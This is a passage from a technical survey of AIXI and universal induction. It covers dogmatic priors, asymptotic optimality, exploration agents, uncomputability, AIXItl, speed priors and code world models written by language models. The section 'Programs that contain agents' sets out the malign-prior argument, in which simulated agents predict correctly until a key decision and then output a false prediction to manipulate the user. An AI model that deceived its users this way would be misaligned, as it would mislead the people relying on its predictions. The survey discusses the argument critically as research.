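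While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to its percepts, so their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), whatever it observes. With rewards between 0 and 1, leaving π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so the expected return from leaving is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The expected return from staying on π is the same as it would be under ξ alone, and if it is above ε, the agent stays.

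With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent expects a return of at most 1/101 from leaving π. If π is to do nothing and the agent expects a return of 0.02 from it, the agent will keep doing nothing, even if any other action would actually earn a reward of 1 at every step forever.

As a predictor, ξ′ is nearly as good as ξ. Since ξ′ is at least 0.005 times ξ on every history, its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, however long the agent runs. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows π. A change of prior that adds less than eight bits to a predictor's total loss can therefore make an agent lose almost all of its reward.

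Leike and Hutter show that in a bandit problem, where each of several actions ("arms") has its own fixed reward distribution, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm whose expected reward is above zero. They also show that when the task is to guess the next bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Leike and Hutter also describe a universal prior that makes all policies equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The universal machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions. All keys are equally probable, so the percepts have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Every program for this machine is longer than m bits. Leike and Hutter consider both this machine and the one behind the dogmatic prior unnatural.

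A small class offers only partial protection. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the construction to classes that do not contain their own mixture. The construction pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically under π but punishes any departure from it, and gives the copies much more weight than the originals. The class must contain these copies, and a designer who chooses a small class can leave them out. Leike and Hutter name one safe class, the ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can never permanently lose access to any state. In this class, a Bayesian agent's return approaches the best possible return if the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

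### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, since no policy has a higher expected return under its mixture ξ. This holds for any mixture, including the dogmatic one, so we can infer little from it about how well the agent does in the true environment.

Legg–Hutter intelligence scores a policy by its average return over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the score uses the same prior as the agent. With other priors in the score, according to Leike and Hutter, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest.

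Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any two policies that act differently, some computable environment produces the history at which they first choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes one policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

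In a class without such environments, Pareto optimality can rule out some policies. With only the two environments from the example, always taking B is not Pareto-optimal, because an agent that starts with B and switches to A after a reward of 0 does just as well in environment 1 and better in environment 2. Always taking A is still Pareto-optimal, because no other policy earns as much in environment 2.

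Self-optimisation is a more demanding property. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its expected return approaches the best possible return in every environment of the class, along every infinite history. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. No policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI. Some smaller classes, such as the ergodic processes above, do have self-optimising policies, so a Bayesian agent for one of those classes has a stronger guarantee than AIXI.

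### Acting optimally in the long run

A weaker goal is asymptotic optimality, which considers only the histories that the agent produces. Let the gap at step t be the best expected return available in the true environment minus the expected return of the agent's policy, both from the current history onward. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the average gap over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps on which they occur goes to zero.

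In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. His result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class. According to Lattimore and Hutter's summary, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), a later paper by Orseau, relates the difficulty to the agent's active role, which has no counterpart in sequence prediction. The problem can arise even in a small class, as in the two-action example, where the gap in environment 1 is 0.5 at every step.

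Lattimore and Hutter prove that under any computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of computable environments. In an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" many times in a row, because each such run lowers its return. With γ = 0.9, after some step T it must never take "down" three times in a row.

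A second environment is the same until step T. From then on, the third "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". The agent never completes such a run, so it sees no difference between the two environments and earns at most 1/2, whereas always taking "down" would be worth at least 0.81. This proof needs an infinite class of environments, because T depends on the agent and the class must contain a suitable environment for every T.

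Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment can run the agent's program to predict its action and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. They argue that such an environment is about as complex as the agent and is unlikely to occur unless the world is adversarial. The result also does not apply to a class of environments that excludes such cases.

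The other result is that no policy, computable or not, is even weakly asymptotically optimal if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). This weighting makes the agent very far-sighted. Its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, so exploring far enough ahead takes up a fixed share of its life each time.

### Adding exploration

With geometric discounting (a constant discount factor γ), Lattimore and Hutter give an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. At step n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n. Otherwise, it follows the best policy for the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history.

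With natural logarithms, this gives about 14 bursts and roughly 100 random actions in the first million steps, so the average loss per step from exploration tends to zero. But the bursts never stop, and they get longer. With probability 1, one of them eventually contains whatever sequence of actions exposes a serious error in the agent's model. Single random actions would not always be enough, as the three "downs" in a row show.

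*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that explores by drawing one environment at random according to the posterior weights, following the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then drawing again. In the example with actions A and B, the agent draws environment 1 with probability 0.05 each time. It therefore takes 20 draws on average to try B, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it.

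Several other agents have guarantees of this kind. BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's doctoral thesis, adds phases in which it seeks as much information as possible. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) covers agents that act on the most favourable model still under consideration. Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), settled whether a policy with random choices can be strongly asymptotically optimal, a question still open in 2016. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, which predicts returns instead of percepts.

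| Agent | How it explores | What happens to the gap | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst agent | Random bursts, increasingly rare and long | Its average over time goes to zero, with probability 1 | Deterministic computable environments, geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Phases that maximise expected information gain | Its average over time goes to zero, with probability 1 | Effective horizon grows more slowly than time |
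| Thompson sampling | Acts on an environment drawn from the posterior | Its expected value goes to zero | Countable class that contains the true environment |
| Optimistic agents | Act on the most favourable model | It goes to zero | Finite or compact class |
| Inq | Explores more when it expects to learn more | It goes to zero, with probability 1 | Computable environments, bounded horizon |
| AIQI | Random actions at a constant rate | It eventually stays within a chosen ε, with probability 1 | Grain of truth for its predictions of return |

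None of the guarantees for the universal class specifies how long learning takes, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large. The agents can also keep making mistakes. Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it can keep drawing environments in which a shortcut has just opened, no matter how long it runs. In their example with γ = 0.9, each attempt to take such a shortcut puts the agent's value at least 0.045 below the optimum.

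Extra exploration can also be wasteful in a small class. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the rest give nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the 0.99 and, over 100 steps, earns 1 less in total than an agent that knows the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the right one, so it earns about 50 less.

Asymptotic optimality also gives the agent no reason to avoid traps, which are situations with low rewards that it can never leave. Once the agent is in a trap where all actions are equally bad, every policy is optimal, so the gap between its value and the optimal value is zero. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore the traps too, because they might hide something valuable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020)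 shows that, unless the agent can reach near-maximal rewards forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every conceivable event to happen or to become impossible. Such an agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. The paper concludes that it can be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, and suggests more research on how a "parent" could guide an agent past such dangers.

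Thompson sampling has a stronger guarantee in environments without traps. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if, for large t, an agent that has acted badly until step t can switch to the optimal policy and lose almost nothing from then on. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some mild conditions, the average reward per step that Thompson sampling loses, compared with the best policy for the true environment, goes to zero.

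If the environment can contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo, the agent may have no way to guarantee success even when it has only two models to consider. Suppose it must choose between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever door the agent chooses, it gets 0 forever in one of the two environments, and no predictor or exploration rule can change that.

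### Dependence on the reference machine

The dogmatic prior would matter less if there were an objective way to choose the universal machine. One could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard one, but a dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. For ε = 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translating in the other direction requires a description of π, but π can be as simple as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter also object that the requirement just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. They cite Markus Müller, who tried to find a natural machine by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, and proved that no such distribution exists.

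Critics of Solomonoff induction raise the same problem for prediction. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count Tom Sterkenburg among those who challenge the method's status as a gold standard, and cite him for the question of what low complexity is relative to, and why. The question is serious because, for any probability distribution, one can build a code that gives the most probable strings the shortest descriptions. Any prior therefore counts as a preference for simplicity in some language.

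Different universal predictors converge to the same forecasts given enough data, so a common reply is that the choice of universal machine eventually stops mattering. But computable approximations to Solomonoff induction do not always converge, so anyone who uses one cannot rely on this reply. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth argues that the reply therefore conflicts with the usual answer to the objection that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, which is to point to such approximations.

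Ebtekar and colleagues start from the fact that learning requires some initial bias. Suppose that an unknown function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range, and that it has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and equal numbers of them return each possible value for 0. A learner that gives all functions equal weight therefore can't do better than chance. Past success with simple functions doesn't solve the problem, because predicting which functions will come up next is also a learning problem.

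They measure simplicity by how easily a predictor can be specified using the information someone already has, rather than looking for an absolute measure. A few words specify the whole text of *Hamlet* to someone who has a copy, but someone without one needs a full transcript. They call this existing information an information vantage point and represent it as a string q that the universal machine can read while running a program. M^q is Solomonoff's predictor M for a machine with access to q. If q contains the code for a more suitable machine, a short program can find it there and run it.

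Their main theorem compares M^q with the predictor μₚ that a program p defines. It measures what p contributes by

MI^q(p : x) = log₂ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x),

where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. This is the number of bits by which access to p reduces the total log loss on x for a predictor that already has q. For all p, q and x,

loss of M^q on x − loss of μₚ on x ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant.

The constant depends only on the universal machine. The bound holds because a predictor with access to p can run it, so M^p does at least as well as μₚ up to a constant. The regret of M^q against μₚ is therefore at most log₂(M^p(x)/M^q(x)) plus a constant. The log ratio equals the gain from adding p to q minus the gain from adding q to p. The second gain can't be negative by more than a constant, so the regret is at most the first gain plus a constant.

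The theorem implies that a predictor can beat M^q by 100 bits only if its code contains about 100 bits of information that q lacks about the data, such as next year's sports results. A long random seed makes a program much more complex, but it does not raise the bound much if the seed is unrelated to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create the missing information. They conclude that no realistic predictor is substantially better than M^q, but they do not claim that M^q will predict accurately.

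This is a good answer for prediction, but it does not solve the problem for agents. The theorem bounds log loss only up to a constant, and the log loss of the dogmatic mixture with ε = 0.01 exceeds that of the ordinary mixture by less than eight bits. Because the bound allows differences of this size, it cannot rule out a prior that keeps the agent on a useless policy.

The designer of a mixture over a small class sets the weights directly, so the mixture does not need a universal machine. The designer still has to justify the choice of models, and the idea of a vantage point suggests including the good predictors already available.

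### Programs that contain agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some programs in the universal prior could manipulate whoever uses it. Mark Xu explains the argument in a 2020 post, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some very short programs simulate entire universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces very complex patterns from a few simple rules for switching cells in a grid on and off. Agents with goals of their own will probably evolve in some of these universes.

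Such agents might work out that people in another universe base important decisions on the universal prior. They could then arrange for their own universe's program to output correct predictions until a decision they care about, when it would output a false one.

The agents gain influence only if their program has enough weight compared with a direct model of the data. Supporters of the argument expect it to, because a direct model must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from, which may take many bits. The agents can write their output wherever is easiest to describe. They can also concentrate on data that someone uses for important decisions, without their program needing extra code to identify those data.

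Suppose the honest model takes 500 bits and the agents' program takes 490. The agents' program starts with about a thousand times as much weight and keeps that advantage as long as its predictions are correct. Its first false prediction eliminates it and adds about ten bits to the mixture's log loss. That is well within the theorem's bound on the total, and the theorem does not restrict when the loss occurs. If the false prediction leads to an irreversible decision, eliminating the program afterwards does not undo the decision.

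The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program cannot compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. The malign prior argument therefore requires that understanding the prior well enough to manipulate it takes much less computing power than using it. A commenter replies that algorithms for the same problem often vary greatly in efficiency, and that the agents only need a more efficient algorithm than the one that runs them.

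Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the work on missing probability, used to reject the malign prior argument for a different reason. Wyeth's view was that if the universal prior assigns high probability to its data coming from a simulation whose creators will interfere, then perhaps we should believe this too, and it would be wrong to call it an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth partly retracts this, because the universal prior treats the predictor as outside the world it predicts, although any real predictor is part of that world. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that a more general argument, which does not depend on Solomonoff induction, leads to the same conclusion.

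This argument is informal. Its conclusion depends on how many bits the honest program needs compared with the manipulative one, and nobody has calculated either number. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests induction over programs with limited running time as an easier case to reason about. The argument does not apply to a mixture over a small class of simple models, because none of them can simulate a universe in which agents evolve. It could still apply to a search over all programs within a time limit, if the limit is long enough to run such a simulation.

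## Computing limits and searching over programs within a time bound

A computer can estimate Solomonoff's mixture by running all programs in parallel. The estimate improves for as long as the computer runs, but no one can tell from the computation how large the remaining error is. Several methods therefore keep programs as hypotheses but limit their running time. They include AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, and more recent agents in which a language model writes the program.

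### How uncomputable the ideal is

An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in turns and adding 2^(−length of p) to a total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x).

No program can compute M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a sequence in which M assigns each binary symbol a conditional probability of at most 1/2. M's log loss is therefore at least one bit per symbol, so its total loss grows without limit. If M were computable, the sequence would be too, and by dominance M's total loss on it would stay below a constant, which is a contradiction.

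Forecasts are harder to compute than M. A program estimates the forecast M(xa)/M(x) by dividing one rising estimate by another, so the result can move up and down as the computation continues. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. The forecasts are only limit computable, which means that some program's successive answers approach the true value. Solomonoff's rescaled forecasts are also limit computable. Removing the programs that stall makes the mixture harder to compute, because no finite computation can confirm that a program will keep printing forever. For at least some universal machines, the resulting mixture is not limit computable.

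Suppose that after a day of computation, programs with a total weight of 0.010 have printed x1 and programs with a total weight of 0.002 have printed x0. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.17 that the next bit is 0. One 7-bit program, with a weight of about 0.008, is still running. If it prints x0 on the second day, the probability rises to 0.50. If it never prints anything more, it has no effect, and no general test can tell in advance which will happen.

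Cutting off the sum after a fixed time therefore leaves an unknown error. No rule can calculate how long to run for a desired precision, because such a rule would make M computable, which is impossible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls a function estimable if a program can approximate it to any precision chosen in advance, and limit computable if the precision of each approximation may remain unknown.

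AIXI adds planning to these forecasts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, place it in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the help a computer would need to solve them. Level 1 contains the computable functions. Level 2 contains the limit computable functions, which a computer could calculate if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program stops. Each further level needs an oracle for the machines of the level below. The table gives the levels known to suffice.

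| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, one-line equation | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive form | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows its environment (a proper measure) | 2 | 1 |

Finding a policy within ε of the optimum is one level easier than finding an exactly optimal one because the agent doesn't have to resolve ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the agent can keep refining its estimates forever without establishing that they are equal. An agent that accepts a small loss can stop comparing once both estimates are precise enough. With an infinite horizon, the one-line equation needs an extra level because, unlike the recursive form, it counts rewards only in futures that never end.

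The last row shows that an agent in a known environment can compute nearly optimal actions. AIXI can't be computed, even approximately, because of its mixture. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which computing any policy within 1/9 of AIXI's optimum would solve the halting problem.

AIXI is provably uncomputable for every universal machine. The proof uses an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent follows AIXI's policy and a reward of 1 forever after it departs from that policy. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have a prior weight w > 0. As AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, the return it expects from following that policy eventually falls below w. Departing is worth at least w, so AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

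### AIXItl

The most direct remedy, which Hutter considers first, is to limit the mixture to environment models of at most l bits that need at most t steps of computation. The limited mixture keeps the weights 2^(−length) and Bayes' rule, and it dominates every model within the limits. The time per action is proportional to the number of possible futures times 2^l times t. For the earlier example with 280 trillion futures and a limit of 30 bits, this means about 3 × 10²³ model evaluations.

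Hutter rejects this design because it can be called superior only to agents that also search all futures by brute force. In chess, a brute-force minimax player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly, so beating it proves little.

AIXItl therefore searches over policies. Each candidate program p reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate w of the return it will earn. A program that overestimates its return could win every comparison, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that, for every possible history, w is no higher than the expected return of p under the full, uncomputable mixture ξ.

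The algorithm has five steps:

1. Write down every string of P bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for at most t steps. If it does not finish, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
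5. Receive the next percept, add it to every program's input, and return to step 3. The programs continue from their stored work.

Checking the proofs takes time of order P² × 2^P, where P is the maximum proof length in bits, but this is done only once. Each action then takes time of order t × 2^l, where t is the time limit for each program and l is the maximum program length in bits. If each program runs for one second on a single processor, an action takes about 34 years with a 30-bit limit and about 4 × 10²² years with a 100-bit limit. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. For proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check.

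Hutter's optimality theorem compares AIXItl with every program of at most l bits that needs at most t steps per action and has a proof of at most P bits. On every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any such program. But a claim is only a lower bound on expected return, so AIXItl can follow a program with a lower expected return. For example, it follows a program with an expected return of 0.3 and a claim of 0.3 over one with an expected return of 0.9 and a provable claim of only 0.2.

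There may also be good programs for which no short proof, or no proof at all, shows that they never overestimate their future reward. Another difficulty is that AIXItl can change programs at every step, so a program may have to continue a strategy that a different program began. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game.

With more time and longer proofs, the claims can approach the best value under ξ. For non-negative rewards, a program can approximate this value from below, stop after a fixed number of steps and use the result as its claim. There is a proof that this claim is never too high, because every intermediate result is a lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter note that this property helps show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the proof system.

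AIXItl has no replacement predictor in the usual sense. It never calculates the probability of a percept, and the mixture appears only in the statement to be proved. AIXItl can use proofs about slow programs in the mixture without running those programs. For example, if a proof shows that a fast program computes the same digits of π as a short, slow one, a policy can use the fast program while the prior weight comes from the short one.

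### Speed priors

A fixed time limit excludes any program that exceeds it, even by one step. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) instead gives slower programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike proved the first loss bounds for the speed prior and proposed a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016).

Schmidhuber's version comes from an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − length) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. A string gets more probability if short programs print it in early phases. Up to a constant factor, the resulting prior is

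S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2 × length of p) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs that print x and t(p, x) is the number of steps p needs to do so. The variant by Filan and colleagues counts the length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x).

In S_Kt, doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. If a 10-bit program needs a million steps and a 20-bit program needs 100, Solomonoff's prior gives the 10-bit program 1,024 times as much weight as the 20-bit one. S_Fast gives the 10-bit program about 105 times as much weight, while S_Kt gives the 20-bit program about 10 times as much.

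The loss bound for a deterministic sequence again follows from dominance. If a program p prints the first n symbols in t steps, S_Kt gives them a probability of at least 2^(−length of p)/t, so the total log loss is at most the length of p plus log₂ t. For a 100-bit program that needs n² steps, this is about 140 bits after a million symbols, and it grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. Solomonoff's predictor would have a bound of about 100 bits at any length, ignoring the constant.

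S_Kt also has a guarantee for random processes whose probabilities a program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. For losses between 0 and 1 per step, its expected total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the process by at most

2D + 2√(E × D),

where E is the informed forecaster's expected loss and D grows no faster than log n. The extra loss is therefore of order √(n log n) at most, and the extra loss per step goes to zero.

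Filan and colleagues could not extend this result to S_Fast. A program for a random process reads the random draws from its input, so n coin flips add n bits to its length. S_Fast counts these bits twice, so it gives the flips a weight of about 2^(−2n) instead of 2^(−n). The resulting bound grows in proportion to n, so it guarantees nothing useful. Like S_Kt, S_Fast makes only logarithmically many errors on deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time.

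If the computation of either prior is stopped early, the error has a known bound, which is not true of M. After k phases of FAST, all later phases together can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast(x). Forty phases take about 86 trillion steps and leave an error below one trillionth. That error is still too large for a 20-bit string with no pattern, because S_Fast(x) may itself be only about 2^(−40). In general, the number of phases needed grows with the length of the string, and the computing time grows exponentially.

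S_Kt is much harder to compute because long programs contribute more to it. After k phases, the bound on what is missing is 2/(k + 1), so halving it takes twice as many phases, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before. The algorithm therefore needs doubly exponential time. If the data come from a program that runs in polynomial time, the running time falls to polynomial for S_Fast and exponential for S_Kt.

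Neither prior has a general polynomial-time approximation. If one existed, a program could use it to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence that always continues with the symbol the predictor considers less likely. The predictor would then be wrong at every step, which contradicts the guarantee that it makes only logarithmically many errors. The same argument applies to M, because a predictor that learns every sequence computable within some class of time limits cannot itself be computed within that class.

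Vladimir Vovk avoided this problem in 1989 by fixing the time limit in advance. His predictor runs in polynomial time and predicts processes that stay within one chosen polynomial limit, but it offers no guarantee for processes that need a larger polynomial. All these results concern sequences that the predictor does not influence, so an agent would still need a planner and a version of the prior that takes actions as input.

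### Sampling programs

Monte Carlo methods replace a sum over all programs with a random sample. The simplest version feeds random bits to the universal machine and keeps the runs that reproduce the data. If the only program that reproduces the data is 50 bits long, finding it takes about 10¹⁵ attempts on average.

*A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (Di Franco, 2010) proposes a less wasteful design that uses recurrent neural networks as the programs. These networks feed part of their output back in as memory and can imitate a Turing machine with limited memory. They produce an output at every step, so none can stall. The algorithm draws their parameters at random instead of training them, favoring networks that need fewer bits to describe at a given precision. This description length stands in for K(ν). Because simple networks are rare,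 the algorithm uses techniques for estimating the probability of rare events.

After each observation, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update the weight it gives each network. Eventually a few networks have most of the weight. The algorithm then samples a new set of networks in proportion to these weights and changes the copies slightly, so that it also tries nearby parameters.

The agent plans by sampling continuations of the history from the networks, averaging the returns of those that begin with each action, and taking the action with the highest average. Unlike AIXI's models, these networks predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The time limit is implicit, since a network must produce its prediction before the next percept arrives.

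Di Franco suggests sampling 2^n networks for n parameters, which is already about a million networks when n is 20. The paper leaves experiments to a second part, so it provides no evidence that the method finds good models with a practical amount of computation.

### World models written by a language model

A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, can generate plausible programs without listing all the shorter ones first. An agent can use such a program as its environment model and test it against recorded experience.

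WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, works this way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its language model writes Python functions for the environment's state, transitions and rewards. The finished functions run without further calls to the language model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that WorldCoder learns from little data and can adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

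WorldCoder stores its candidate programs in a tree and uses Thompson sampling to choose which one the language model should revise next. This favours programs that fit the data well or have had few revisions. The Thompson sampling agent in the previous section used the technique to choose an environment to act on. GIF-MCTS, a related method from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), uses Monte Carlo tree search to guide the writing and debugging of programs.

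Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that searching for one large program does not scale well beyond simple grid worlds. Their system combines hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The probability of the next observation is proportional to the product

Π pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the weight of program i.

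A product suits partial rules better than an average does. Suppose an object can move to three places. One program gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has no rule for this object and gives each 1/3. With weights of 1, their normalised product is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while their equal average is 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22. A product can therefore combine models that each have rules for only a few things, without requiring every model to predict everything as a mixture does.

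The language model writes deterministic programs, and the system adds noise so that no outcome has probability zero. The system then weights the programs to maximize the probability of the recorded data and removes those with very low weights. It repeats the process when new data arrive.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions with rearranged or additional objects. Each model started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and trained for at most 3,000 more steps. The researchers compared the system with WorldCoder, with a language model that chose the actions itself, and with PPO, a standard method that learns a policy without a world model. The Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score is positive only if the agent collects a key.

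| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World did best with little data and was the only system to collect the key. At Pong, however, PPO overtook it after more than a million steps and clearly beat it. PoE-World also depends on software that turns each frame into a list of objects, and the researchers had to adapt that software by hand for each game.

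In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) give a language model the written rules of a board or card game and records of a few random games. The model writes functions for the legal moves, the effects of each move, the rewards and the probabilities of chance events. Each recorded move becomes a set of automatic tests. The model receives the error messages from failed tests and revises the code until it passes every test or the budget runs out. During play, Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished program to plan moves.

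In games with hidden cards, the planner also has to estimate the hidden information. The language model therefore writes a function that samples possible game histories compatible with the player's observations. The tests check that a sampled history reproduces those observations, but not that it is sampled with the correct probability, so the function is only a rough substitute for Bayes' rule.

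The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. Gemini, a 2025 Google language model, chose its moves directly. Five of the games involved hidden information, and four were new, so the language model could not have learned those four from its training data.

Three papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to get small language models to write such game programs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes AutoWebWorld, which represents websites as finite-state machines whose transitions a program can check. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the rules of a visual world as code, and a video model turns the resulting states into images. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that writing and revising the programs can take substantial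 resources.

These systems keep less of the universal mixture than the earlier methods do:

| Method | Hypotheses in use | Penalty for length | Response to new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited mixture | All models within the limits | Yes | Bayes' rule |
| AIXItl | All policies with a suitable proof | Only within the definition of value | Takes the action with the highest claim |
| Speed priors | All programs | Yes, and for running time | Bayes' rule, to a chosen precision |
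| Sampled networks | A weighted sample | Approximate | Bayes' rule within the sample |
| WorldCoder | One program, chosen from a tree | None | The language model revises the code |
| PoE-World | A weighted product of small programs | None | New programs and newly fitted weights |
| Code world models for games | One program | None | None during play |

The language model's training plays part of the prior's role by determining which programs the model is likely to write. The final predictions are not weighted by the probabilities of writing those programs, so the dominance inequality does not bound the loss. A single deterministic program has infinite log loss the first time it is wrong, whereas a mixture can shift weight to another of its models.

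An agent that plans with one program also has no reason to explore, as in the earlier two-action example. It needs another source of varied experience, such as the random games that Lehrach and colleagues record beforehand.

Random games can miss rules that matter in serious play. If a rule affects one move in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a record of 1,000 independent moves contains no example of it, and a program without the rule then passes every test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage of planning with code in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that perfect accuracy on random games does not guarantee that a program is good enough to play with.

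## Context tree weighting as the predictor of a working agent

MC-AIXI-CTW was the first practical agent built directly from AIXI's definition. Veness and colleagues described it in 2010 and published the full account in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2011. Unlike the program-writing systems in the previous section, the agent keeps an exact Bayesian average, but it gives up general programs and considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits.

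The average comes from context tree weighting (CTW), a data compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens presented in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (1995). They call it a "double mixture" because it averages over both the model's structure and its parameters.

### Prediction suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree is a binary tree that maps the recent bits of a sequence to a probability for the next one. A lookup starts at the root and follows the branch for the most recent bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is a 1.

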